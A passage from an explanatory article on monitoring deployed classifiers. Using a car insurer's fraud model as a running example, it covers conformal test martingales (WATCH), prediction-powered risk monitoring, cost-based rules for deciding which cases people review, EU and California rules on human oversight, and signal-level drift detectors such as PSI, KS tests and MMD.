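These guarantees cover the first alarm but not how to respond to it. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package that includes martingales with and without restarts but, by design, leaves decisions such as retraining to the operator.

### Adapting to harmless input shift

A standard test martingale may raise an alarm about any change in the data, even when the change, such as one caused by a hailstorm, makes the classifier more accurate. WATCH (Weighted Adaptive Testing for Changepoint Hypotheses) is meant to avoid such alarms. It applies importance weights to the reference cases to test whether P(Y given X) has stayed the same and whether the monitor has correctly estimated any change in P(X).

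Suppose 100 reference claims include five hail claims, and the classifier made its five largest errors on these. A new hail claim has an error smaller than exactly two of those five. With u = 0.5, its ordinary p-value is 2.5/101 (0.025). After the storm, hail claims arrive three times as often, so small p-values become common and the gambler gets rich. Weighting each hail claim by 3 and every other claim by 0.89 raises the new claim's p-value to 7.5/103 (0.073). With correct weights, the p-values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gambler can't expect to gain.

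A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, runs alongside the weighted one. When its wealth passes a set level, WATCH starts to estimate the weights. Prinster and colleagues also use the two martingales together for diagnosis:

| Input-only martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Input shift to which the weights can adapt |
| High | High | Input shift too extreme for the weights |
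| Low | High | Concept shift |

WATCH could in principle detect the gang with the forged invoices. The features stay the same, so the input-only martingale stays low, while the weighted martingale grows as investigators discover frauds that the classifier missed. But the weighted martingale needs the label of every case, so at the insurer it would run weeks behind. The diagnosis can also be wrong if two changes happen at once. If the gang starts in the week of the hailstorm, both martingales may rise, and the table would suggest an extreme input shift. A failed join can have the same effect.

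Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on datasets including one on medical spending. After 500 of 3,000 test cases, they shifted the population towards younger and better-educated patients, whose spending should be easier to predict. The model's 90% prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but the weighted one did not, and its intervals became narrower.

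In tests with corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard martingale. It missed slightly more changes when the corruption was mild and slightly fewer when it was severe. Whether WATCH can adapt to a shift also depends on how well it estimates the weights. In one simulation, it raised an alarm when it estimated them with logistic regression, but adapted to the same shift when it used a small neural network.

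They also simulated concept shifts by altering the labels, and compared WATCH with a method that tracks how often the true value falls outside the prediction interval. Both methods had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. WATCH needed 116 cases on average to detect the change in the medical data, compared with 537 for the other method, and was more than three times as fast on the two other datasets. The comparison favours WATCH, because the other method responds only when there is enough evidence that the intervals miss the true value more often, whereas WATCH can respond to any change in the errors that the weights don't explain, even one that makes the intervals contain the true value too often. When Prinster and colleagues instead fixed the average time to a false alarm, WATCH's advantage was much smaller, and on bike-rental data the two methods were about equally fast.

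The theory behind WATCH had to be corrected. Ville's inequality applies only if the p-values are independent, and the first four versions of the paper claimed that weighting always made them so. Prinster and colleagues found the gap after using a language model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory. The paper now includes a counterexample with three cases, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. If they are equal, the third is also a fair coin flip, and otherwise it repeats the second. With correct weights, each p-value is still evenly spread between 0 and 1, but a gambler who bets on the third p-value only when the second is below 0.5 makes an average profit of 8.3%.

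The paper now assumes *bag sufficiency*, which means that a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues point out that independent cases satisfy this automatically, so their experiments are unaffected. WATCH also departs from the theory in practice because it stops adding to its reference data once it starts to adapt. All later p-values share the same reference cases, so they are not strictly independent. The guarantee holds only if the reference set is large enough to represent the true distribution of errors exactly, or if the operator collects a new set for every case. With a few hundred reference cases, the 1% limit is an approximation.

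### Many machine-made labels and a few true ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, test directly whether a model has become worse by more than the operator is willing to tolerate. Their method, PPRM, needs a few true labels at each step and a second model that labels all the cases. It estimates the deployed model's error rate as

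estimated error = E_true + η · (E_unreviewed − E_reviewed)

E_true is the error rate on the reviewed cases according to human reviewers. E_reviewed is the error rate on the same cases according to the machine-made labels, and E_unreviewed is the error rate on all other cases according to those labels. η determines how much the estimate relies on the machine-made labels.

Suppose the insurer's staff review 50 randomly chosen claims and find that the classifier got 4% of them wrong. According to the machine-made labels, it got 6% of these 50 claims wrong and 5% of the other 950. With η = 1, the estimate is 4% + 5% − 6%, or 3%. However bad the second model is, its mistakes cancel out on average because they affect both machine-made rates equally. But this is true only if the reviewed claims are a random sample. If staff review only claims with high fraud scores, the two rates describe different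 kinds of claims.

The second model makes the estimate more precise if it tends to find errors where people do. Suppose the true labels and the second model's labels both give an error rate of 4%, and the errors they mark have a correlation of 0.78. With the 50 true labels alone, a day's estimate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Adding the second model's labels lowers it to 1.9, but would raise it to 4.0 if there were no correlation. PPRM therefore adjusts η over time, using only data from earlier steps to keep the estimate unbiased.

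The alarm compares the average error rate since deployment with the error rate on the reference data. PPRM calculates a lower bound L for the former, valid at all times at once, and an upper bound U for the latter. It raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerance

If the true average never exceeds the reference error rate by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses. This guarantee holds even if P(Y given X) changes or the second model is inaccurate. PPRM has some true labels from every step, so the impossibility results for unlabelled data don't apply. Zhang and colleagues mostly set δ to 25%, far more lenient than the 1% in the WATCH comparison.

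The first experiment added more and more noise to the photographs given to an image classifier. Each step supplied one true label and 15 machine-made ones. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a method that used only the true labels. A method without any labels raised no alarm during the test. PPRM also beat the method that used only true labels when the classifier itself produced the machine-made labels and the loss took its confidence into account.

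In the language-model case study, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from several benchmarks, including medical ones. From step 200, it received harder questions that a larger model had answered wrongly. Its average error passed the tolerated level at step 280, and PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 when using the true labels alone. Stronger labelling models shortened the average time to an alarm, from 509 steps with the weakest of five to 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. In a separate check without harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target.

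These savings are modest, and a poor second model may save nothing. In an image test with an inaccurate labelling model, PPRM did about as well as using the true labels alone when it adjusted η, and could do worse without the adjustment. An unreliable LLM judge would therefore slow the insurer down but would not invalidate the guarantee.

Some of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. Suppose the insurer's classifier has an error rate of 3% for 200 days and then 8%, and the insurer tolerates an increase of 2 points. The average doesn't pass 5% until 134 days after the change, so even a monitor with access to every label shouldn't raise an alarm before then. Restarting the average every month would shorten the wait, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

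PPRM also needs true labels at every step. Zhang and colleagues tried a version for labels that arrive only at some steps, and it still detected a change sooner than monitoring with the true labels alone. But this version estimates the errors without labels at the steps in between, which again requires an assumption that the operator can't check.

### Claims that arrive in groups

All these guarantees assume some form of independence between cases, but insurance claims are often related. A hailstorm can damage every car in a street, and the number of accidents varies with the day of the week. Suppose the insurer's 1,000 daily claims come in 100 groups of ten neighbours, and either all the claims in a group are for hail or none are. On average, 5% of claims are still for hail, but the daily number varies about three times as much as with independent claims. A 5% test that assumes independence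 would raise a false alarm about this one feature on roughly half of all ordinary days.

A martingale that bets on individual claims has the same problem. Once one claim from a street turns out to be for hail, the gambler can predict the next nine and make money even though nothing has changed. PPRM allows the distribution to change from day to day, so busy Mondays don't break its guarantee, but it assumes that the claims within each day are independent.

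The insurer could treat each day as a single case, as in the table of bets, so that dependence within a day no longer matters. If the days of the week differ, it could use whole weeks instead. But with one bet a week and a multiplier of at most 1.5, reaching the £100 alarm would take at least 12 weeks.

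## How to decide which cases a person reviews

An alarm about the whole classifier may take weeks, and meanwhile the insurer sends out 1,000 decisions a day and has staff to review 50 of them. A rule that Chow published in 1970 is the usual starting point for choosing those 50. It applies to an automatic classifier with a *reject option*, which lets it decline to answer, and it compares the chance of a mistake with the penalty for declining.

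*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and declining to answer has a loss of c, the system should answer "fraud" when the probability of fraud is above 1 − c, answer "honest" when it is below c, and decline in between. With c = 0.2, it answers only when one class has a probability above 80%. If c is above 0.5, the system should always answer, because even a coin toss has an expected loss of only 0.5.

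If an output is wrong with probability p, an error costs L and a review costs c, then a review saves money on average when p is greater than c/L. At the insurer, a review costs £10 and an error £2,000, so the threshold is 0.5%. The cost of a review can also differ between cases. An injury claim might take an hour to read and a claim for a broken windscreen two minutes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of declining to predict can vary by case.

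### Reviewers who make mistakes

The threshold of 0.5% assumes that the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches a share d of the errors and wrongly overturns a share e of the correct outputs, and that a wrongly overturned output also costs L. The expected cost of a case is then

without review: pL

with review: c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)eL

The second line adds up the reviewer's time, the errors that the reviewer misses and the errors that the reviewer introduces. It is smaller than the first when

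p > (c + eL) / ((d + e)L)

With d = 0.7 and e = 0.02, the insurer's threshold is 50/1,440, or 3.5%. If the reviewer catches only 30% of errors, the threshold rises to 7.8%. The insurer can measure d and e in experiments, so it should not guess them from the reviewers' seniority.

Wrongly overturned decisions can add as much as £40 to the expected cost of a review, four times the cost of the reviewer's time. Even if that time were free, the threshold would be 2.8%. Suppose 20 of the day's 1,000 outputs are wrong and the insurer has people review all 1,000. The reviewers correct 14 errors, miss 6 and overturn about 20 correct decisions, so the insurer ends the day with about 26 wrong decisions instead of 20. The insurer could have a colleague confirm each overturned decision. If that halved e and changed nothing else, the threshold would fall to 2.1%.

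### Estimated probabilities

Chow assumed exact probabilities, but a real classifier only estimates them. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performed badly when the estimates were far off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls the rule inappropriate for estimated confidence scores.

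The operator can instead choose the thresholds by their results on labelled data. An *ROC curve* shows, for every possible threshold, the share of frauds a classifier flags and the share of honest claims it flags by mistake. The operator picks the two points on the curve that give the lowest total cost, and a person decides the cases whose scores fall between those two thresholds. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), this method is equivalent to Chow's rule in theory and has done better on real datasets.

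Either way, the insurer only needs to know whether p is above or below 3.5%. It could sort the reference claims by confidence and look for the confidence level at which 3.5% of the classifier's answers were wrong, although this takes a lot of labels. A group of 200 claims at that level would contain 7 errors on average, and any number from 2 to 12 would be unsurprising.

More labels from the reference period would not help with the gang that forges garage invoices. The estimated chance of an error on those claims, based on the reference data, is still 2%, so the rule never selects them, even though the actual chance is now 6%, well above the threshold.

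### More flags than reviewers

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, it flags 18 of those and 49 of the 980 correct ones. Staff then have 67 cases to review but can review only 50, and only 18 of the 67 are errors.

Few of the flagged cases are real errors because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. This is called the *base-rate problem*, and it gets worse as the classifier improves. If only 5 outputs a day were wrong, the same monitor would still flag about 54 cases, and only 4 or 5 of them would be real errors. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in eleven cases out of twelve may well start to skim.

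All 67 flagged cases are still worth reviewing, because 27% of them are wrong, which is above the 3.5% threshold. Only 0.2% of the 933 unflagged cases are wrong, so reviewing them to correct errors is not worthwhile. If the staff pick 50 of the 67 flagged cases at random, they see about 13 of the errors and catch 9 of those.

They can do better by ranking the cases. The expected gain from a review is

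gain = pdL − c − (1 − p)eL

and the staff should start with the largest gains, not the largest p. For example, a windscreen claim where an error costs £500 and p is 10% gives a gain of £16. A fire claim where an error costs £20,000 and p is only 4% gives £166. If some cases take much longer than others, the insurer should rank them by gain per minute of the reviewer's time.

With limited staff, the cut-off is wherever the fiftieth case falls, which can be far above 3.5%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a formal version by Pietraszek, *bounded abstention*, which minimises a weighted cost while keeping the share of rejected cases below a set limit. A variant sets a separate limit for each class, which could stop one kind of claim from taking up all the reviewers' time. The calculation also shows when a limit is too low. Reviewing an average flagged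 case gains the insurer about £337 after paying for the review, so leaving 17 unread costs it about £5,700 a day.

Ranking works if all the day's claims have arrived before anyone starts reviewing them. If the insurer instead lets the 17 leftover cases wait each day, 340 will have piled up after 20 working days, which is nearly seven days' work. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for sending a case to a person depend on the current queue, so a claim worth reviewing when the queue is short may not be worth reviewing when the customer would have to wait a week.

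### Learning to defer

So far d and e have been the same for every case, but people are better at some cases than at others. In *learning to defer*, the system learns to predict from the input when a person will do better than the model. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats consulting an expert on a single case as worthwhile if it is expected to reduce the loss by more than the expert's fee. The expert may be a person or another model.

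Suppose the insurer's classifier is wrong on 10% of claims with handwritten invoices, and the staff are wrong on 12%. The classifier's errors on these claims cost an average of £200 per claim, while the staff's errors and the review together cost £250. On claims with blurred photographs, the classifier is wrong on 6% and the staff on 1%, and the average costs are £120 and £30. A rule based only on the classifier's error rate would send the handwritten invoices to the staff first, although the staff do worse on them. Learning to defer would instead send the claims with blurred photographs, because staff review lowers the average cost of those claims.

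To learn which cases to send to a person, a system needs to know how people perform on each kind of case. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most existing methods involve one model and one person, and learn the assignment rule in advance from labelled data and records of the person's decisions. Such a rule goes out of date when an experienced reviewer leaves. The paper's method instead learns, while the system runs, what each person or model is good at, and uses a queue to keep each one's long-run workload within a limit.

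One difficulty with learning on the job is that the insurer finds out what a reviewer would decide only for the claims it sends to one. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes this feedback as delayed and selective. If the staff do badly on their first few electric-car claims, the system may stop sending them any, and the insurer may never find out that they have improved. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* considers an easier situation, in which the true outcome of every case becomes known and only the expert's answer costs money. That doesn't apply to the insurer, because many of its claims never get a label.

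### Before or after the decision takes effect

The insurer also has to decide when the person steps in.

| Design | What happens to the decision | What the design misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the act | Every decision of a given kind waits for a person | Errors that the reviewer overlooks |
| Escalation by monitor | Only flagged decisions wait | Errors without a flag |
| Reversal after the act | It takes effect, and a person can undo it later | Errors that nobody reports, and harm that nobody can undo |
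| Review of a random sample | It usually takes effect before anyone reads it | Most individual errors |

Having a person approve every decision doesn't depend on a monitor, but it is slow, and people who approve hundreds of correct letters may stop reading them. Logs of people approving software agents' actions can give some idea of how often this happens. Escalating only the cases a monitor flags needs fewer staff and delays fewer customers, but reviewers won't see the errors the monitor misses.

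Reversal relies on someone complaining. A customer whose claim was refused under the flood exclusion knows that hail caused the damage, and so may be better at finding this error than any monitor. But many people who are wrongly refused give up, and fraudsters don't report that they were wrongly paid. If 12 of the day's 20 errors are wrong refusals and a third of those customers appeal, the insurer learns of 4 of the 20.

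If someone will read a claim anyway, reading it in advance delays the customer, while reading it afterwards lets a wrong decision do harm until the insurer reverses it. If the delay costs w and the harm costs h, reading in advance is better when pdh is greater than w. Suppose the delay costs £5 and a wrong refusal that the insurer reverses within a week costs £50. Reading in advance is then better only if p is above 14%, so for most claims it is cheaper to send the letter and correct any mistake later.

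### Decisions that nobody can undo

Suppose the model also decides which damaged cars to send for crushing. Crushing a car that was repairable costs £20,000, while wrongly holding back a car costs only £100 for storage, because the insurer can still crush it next week. Let B be the cost of wrongly holding something back. The threshold becomes

p > (c + eB) / (dL + eB)

which is 12/14,002, or about 1 in 1,170. No estimate of p from the classifier is likely to be accurate at that level. Even 3,500 past decisions without a single error would only just show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is that low. The insurer should therefore have a person approve every car before it is crushed, whatever confidence the model reports.

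A person should review a case before the system acts if the action is permanent, the possible loss is large and waiting does little harm. This doesn't hold when waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A driver stranded on a motorway at night needs a tow truck now, and a checkpoint that delays it may cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. The same is true of a delayed response to a medical alarm. In such cases the insurer or hospital has to compare the harm from a wrong action with the harm from delay, and the better design may be to act at once and have a person check immediately afterwards.

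### Errors that the monitor never flags

In the example with 67 flags, the monitor missed 2 of the 20 errors. The insurer can't learn this from the flagged claims. If the 933 unflagged claims contained 40 errors instead of 2, the reviewers would still see the same 67 flags and 18 errors.

Staff can distinguish these situations by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged claims. If they spend 10 of their 50 daily reviews on this, they will have read 200 claims after 20 days. Those claims would contain about 9 errors if 40 errors a day go unflagged, but usually none if only 2 do. At a catch rate of 70%, the staff would find 6 of the 9. They would also wrongly report about 4 correct decisions as errors, so a second person should check each reported error.

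Each of the day's 933 unflagged claims has a 10 in 933 chance of selection, so an error found in the sample represents about 93 errors among them. A single day's estimate is therefore very rough, and the insurer should average over weeks. It can't fill the sample with claims that look interesting, because it wouldn't know how many others each one represents.

The random sample loses money as a way of correcting errors. At an overall error rate of 2%, each random review costs the insurer about £21 more than it saves if the reviewer's verdict takes effect. The 10 random reviews also replace 10 reviews of flagged claims, which gain £337 each on average, though the insurer would lose less than that by giving up the lowest-ranked flagged claims. In return, it gets an estimate of the errors its monitor misses. A random sample of all claims would also supply the true labels for prediction-powered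 risk monitoring and show how well staff perform on cases that a deferral rule no longer sends them.

### Checkpoints that the law requires

Some decisions must legally be made by a person, whatever the expected gain from review. If the law required a person to decide all of the insurer's refusals, and there were 30 a day, only 20 of the 50 daily reviews would be left to allocate by expected gain.

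The main requirements of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to *high-risk* systems. These include systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Annex III lists the pricing of life and health insurance but not car-insurance claims, so the fraud classifier would probably not count as high-risk.

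The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. For most systems, it doesn't specify which outputs a person has to read. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

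Article 14 also names automation bias and requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to enable overseers to remain aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a system could formally comply with a reviewer whose d is close to zero.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, lists their main duties, which are to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people and support them, monitor the system, and suspend its use if a risk appears. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

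Neither article applies yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before. They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

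Article 72 of the Act requires providers to keep monitoring their high-risk systems after sale, under a written plan. The Omnibus kept this duty but replaced the intended compulsory template for the plan with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish with guidance by 2 September 2027. The new dates cover only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. However, most of the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed, so it is unclear whether Article 72 binds anyone in practice before December 2027.

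The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already applies, whether or not a system is on the high-risk list. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent are exempt, but where an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. If the insurer sold policies in the EU, an automatic refusal of a £2,400 claim could well fall under this article. The insurer would then have to provide at least human intervention on request, which corresponds to reversal after the act rather than approval before it.

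A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person makes the final call. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A fraud score from an outside company could raise the same question if the insurer's staff nearly always follow it. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments were still under negotiation when the Omnibus became law.

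California has gone further for decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. Its governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the statute's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, using the system's data or other information such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

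This checkpoint is stricter than one where the reviewer only has to approve, because a reviewer who finds no supporting evidence must drop the output, so the employee gets the benefit of the doubt. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision. In a dispute, once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. In court, they can also seek an injunction and punitive damages.

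The law doesn't apply where a collective agreement explicitly waives it and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. It doesn't define "primarily relies", so the courts will probably have to decide what the phrase means, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*.

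## Experiments on signal-level detectors

Signal-level detectors calculate a statistic from the raw numbers and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Some compare a batch of new cases with the reference data, and others score each input separately.

### Comparing a batch with the reference data

Lenders use the *population stability index* (PSI) to monitor credit scores. It sorts the values of a feature into B bins and compares the share of reference cases in each bin, rᵢ, with the share of new cases, sᵢ:

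PSI = Σᵢ (sᵢ − rᵢ) · ln(sᵢ / rᵢ)

Every bin whose share has changed adds a positive amount to the PSI, and the usual rule is to raise an alarm when the total exceeds 0.2. When hail claims rise from 5% to 15% of the insurer's total, the hail bin adds 0.11 and the bin for all other claims adds 0.01. The PSI is then 0.12, so a tripling of the hail share raises no alarm.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* (KS test) doesn't need bins. For every value z, it compares the share of reference cases at or below z with the share of new cases at or below z, and takes the largest difference:

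D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

With n new cases and m reference cases, D exceeds about 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m) by chance only 5% of the time. Suppose that 30% of the reference claims and 38% of the new claims come from policies less than a year old, so that D is 0.08. With 1,000 claims on each side, the limit is 0.061 and the test raises an alarm. With only 50 new claims and the same 1,000 reference claims, the limit is 0.197 and the test misses the change. With 100,000 claims on each side, the limit is 0.006 and the test would raise an alarm at a rise from 30% to 31%, which may not matter.

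Both methods usually examine one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of the reference claims are small claims on old cars and half are large claims on new cars. If the small claims now come from new cars and the large ones from old cars, each feature looks the same as before. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole cases:

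MMD² = average k(two reference cases) + average k(two new cases) − 2 · average k(one of each)

Here k measures the similarity between two cases. It is often exp(−distance²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If the insurer codes both features as 0 or 1 and sets σ to 1, the average similarity is 0.57 within each batch and 0.37 between them, which gives an MMD² of 0.40. To test whether chance could produce such a value, the insurer pools all the cases, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a value at least as large.

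The *classifier two-sample test* trains a new classifier to tell reference cases from new ones. If it does better than chance on unseen cases, the two batches differ. With 1,000 reference claims and 1,000 new ones, the insurer could train on half of each and test on the other half. To conclude at the 5% level that the batches differ, the insurer would need the classifier to sort at least 527 of the 1,000 test cases correctly. The classifier also shows which new cases look least like the old ones, so somebody can read them.

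All four test only P(X), so they would miss the gang with the forged invoices.

### Early experiments on images

A photograph contains thousands of pixel values, so an operator has to decide which numbers to test. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the first broad comparison of ways to do this with deep networks. They used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes). They altered part of the test data, for example by adding noise, rotating or shifting the images, or removing many examples of one class. They recorded how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level, with between 10 and 10,000 test images.

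The table gives the share of simulated shifts that some of the methods detected.

| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on a compressed image | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the class probabilities did best overall, even with a Bonferroni correction. This is convenient for operators because a deployed classifier already produces these probabilities. The insurer could run one KS test on the fraud score instead of 14 on the features. But the features can change while the score stays the same, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to construct shifts that such a summary would hide.

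Detection depended heavily on the share of images affected. With 100 images, the KS tests on class probabilities detected 64% of shifts that affected every image, but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. Removing examples of one class was also hard to detect, with a detection rate of 7% at 100 images and 70% at 10,000.

Some of the changes the tests detected were real but harmless. The tests flagged a difference between the official training and test images in MNIST, a split that people had generally treated as random. The sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training images, but this did not meaningfully affect the classifier. In another dataset, the training and test images showed objects from different ranges of angles. The tests detected this too, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles.

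Rabanser and colleagues propose separating harmful shifts from harmless ones by labelling the new images that the classifier two-sample test most confidently identifies as new, then checking the model's accuracy on them. This needs far fewer labels than checking the whole batch, but it may exaggerate the damage when most of the batch is ordinary, because it measures accuracy only on the least familiar images.

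### False alarms on unchanged data

Rabanser and colleagues mostly tested whether methods detect a change, whereas Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted how often five detectors raise an alarm when nothing has changed. He used Adult Income, a public dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 features each, and drew a random batch from it on each of 30 simulated days. Since the batches came from the reference data, every alarm was false. In a second experiment, he gradually raised people's ages by a total of 5 to 20 years over ten days and recorded the share of those days with an alarm.

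The detectors included LSDD (least-squares density difference), a method related to MMD that directly estimates the difference between two distributions. The classifier test raised an alarm when its AUC for telling new cases from reference cases was at least 0.6. The table gives averages over five runs, and the last two columns are for batches of 200.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, 50 cases a day | False-alarm days in 30, 200 cases a day | Days with an alarm, ages up 5 years | Days with an alarm, ages up 20 years |
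|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier test | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

With 50 cases a day, PSI raised an alarm every day although nothing had changed. The reason is that PSI can't be negative, so random differences between the bins add up instead of cancelling out. When the differences are small, PSI is roughly the sum of (sᵢ − rᵢ)² / rᵢ. If nothing has changed, (sᵢ − rᵢ)² averages rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)(1/n + 1/m). Dividing by rᵢ and adding up the B bins gives

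average PSI ≈ (B − 1) · (1/n + 1/m)

Singh used 10 bins and a large reference set, so with 50 cases the average is about 0.18, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2. By the same approximation, an unchanged feature exceeds the threshold on about 35% of days. If any one of 14 such features can raise an alarm and the features are independent, there will be an alarm on more than 99% of days.

The formula doesn't explain all of Singh's results, though. With 100 cases, the average PSI is 0.09 and the formula predicts about 7 alarm days in 30, but Singh counted 29. With 200 cases, it predicts almost none, compared with 1.6 in the experiment. Rare values may be responsible, because the logarithm gives heavy weight to nearly empty bins, but the published results don't break the alarms down by feature.

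MMD never detected the change in age, even when it reached 20 years. It measures the distance between whole cases, so ordinary variation in the other 13 features can hide a change in one. Singh used the default settings, and a different similarity measure might have done better. The KS test can't detect changes in how features combine, but it did well here because the experiment changed only one feature.

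The study used only one dataset and one kind of change. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but his tables show the same false-alarm counts with and without it for each of the three detectors he applied it to. The paper's corrected threshold of 0.007 is also wrong, since 0.05 divided by 14 is about 0.0036. MMD and LSDD test all 14 features together, so their thresholds did not need to be divided by 14.

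It is also unclear how the study combined the results for 14 features into one daily alarm. A single test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 separate tests should give many more, but the KS test averaged 0.4 or fewer at every batch size. An operator who responds whenever any feature fails its test should therefore expect many more false alarms than Singh reports. The comparison with PSI may also be unfair if the study combined the features differently for the two methods.

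Singh recommends PSI only for batches of more than about 200 cases. But no fixed threshold suits every batch size, and the usual 0.2 is too high for the insurer. When the insurer compares two batches of 1,000 claims using two bins (hail and everything else), chance alone pushes PSI above 0.008 on only 5% of days. The hailstorm's PSI of 0.12 is 15 times as high but still below 0.2, so it raises no alarm. The insurer could draw many random batches of 1,000 claims from a long reference period, calculate PSI for each, and set a threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms.

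### Scoring one input

A batch test can show that today's claims differ from the reference claims, but it usually can't identify which claim the staff should open. For that, the insurer needs a score for each input. Suppose it also has a network that classifies photographs of damaged cars as hail, collision or fire, and a customer sends a picture of a flooded car. The network can only output one of its three classes, so a separate detector has to flag that none of them fits.

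The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability*, the network's confidence in its answer. The last layer gives each class a number called a logit. Suppose the logits for a photograph are 5 for hail, 1 for collision and 0 for fire.

1. Raise e to the power of each logit, which gives 148.4, 2.7 and 1.
2. Divide each result by their sum, 152.1, which gives probabilities of 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%.
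3. Take the highest, 97.6%, and flag the photograph if this is below a threshold.

This score depends only on the differences between the logits. If another photograph has logits of 2, −2 and −3, its probabilities are exactly the same, even though the network found less evidence for every class. The *energy score* keeps this information. Instead of dividing by the sum in step 2, the detector takes its logarithm, which is 5.02 for the first photograph and 2.02 for the second. A low value marks an input as unusual. (Strictly, the energy is the negative of this value.)

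Another approach ignores the logits and uses the network's features, the numbers in the layer just before the last one. The most common version measures the *Mahalanobis distance*:

1. Run the reference photographs through the network and record their features.
2. Calculate the average features μ of each class, and a matrix Σ that describes how much features usually vary around these averages and how they vary together.
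3. For a new photograph with features v, calculate (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ) for each class, and take the smallest result.
4. Flag the photograph if this squared distance is above a threshold.

The matrix gives less weight to deviations in directions where ordinary photographs vary a lot. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 4 in another, a photograph 4 units from the average scores 16 if it deviates in the first direction and 1 if it deviates in the second. *Nearest-neighbour* detectors measure how far the new photograph is from the most similar reference photographs rather than from an average.

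### Inputs far from the training data and close to it

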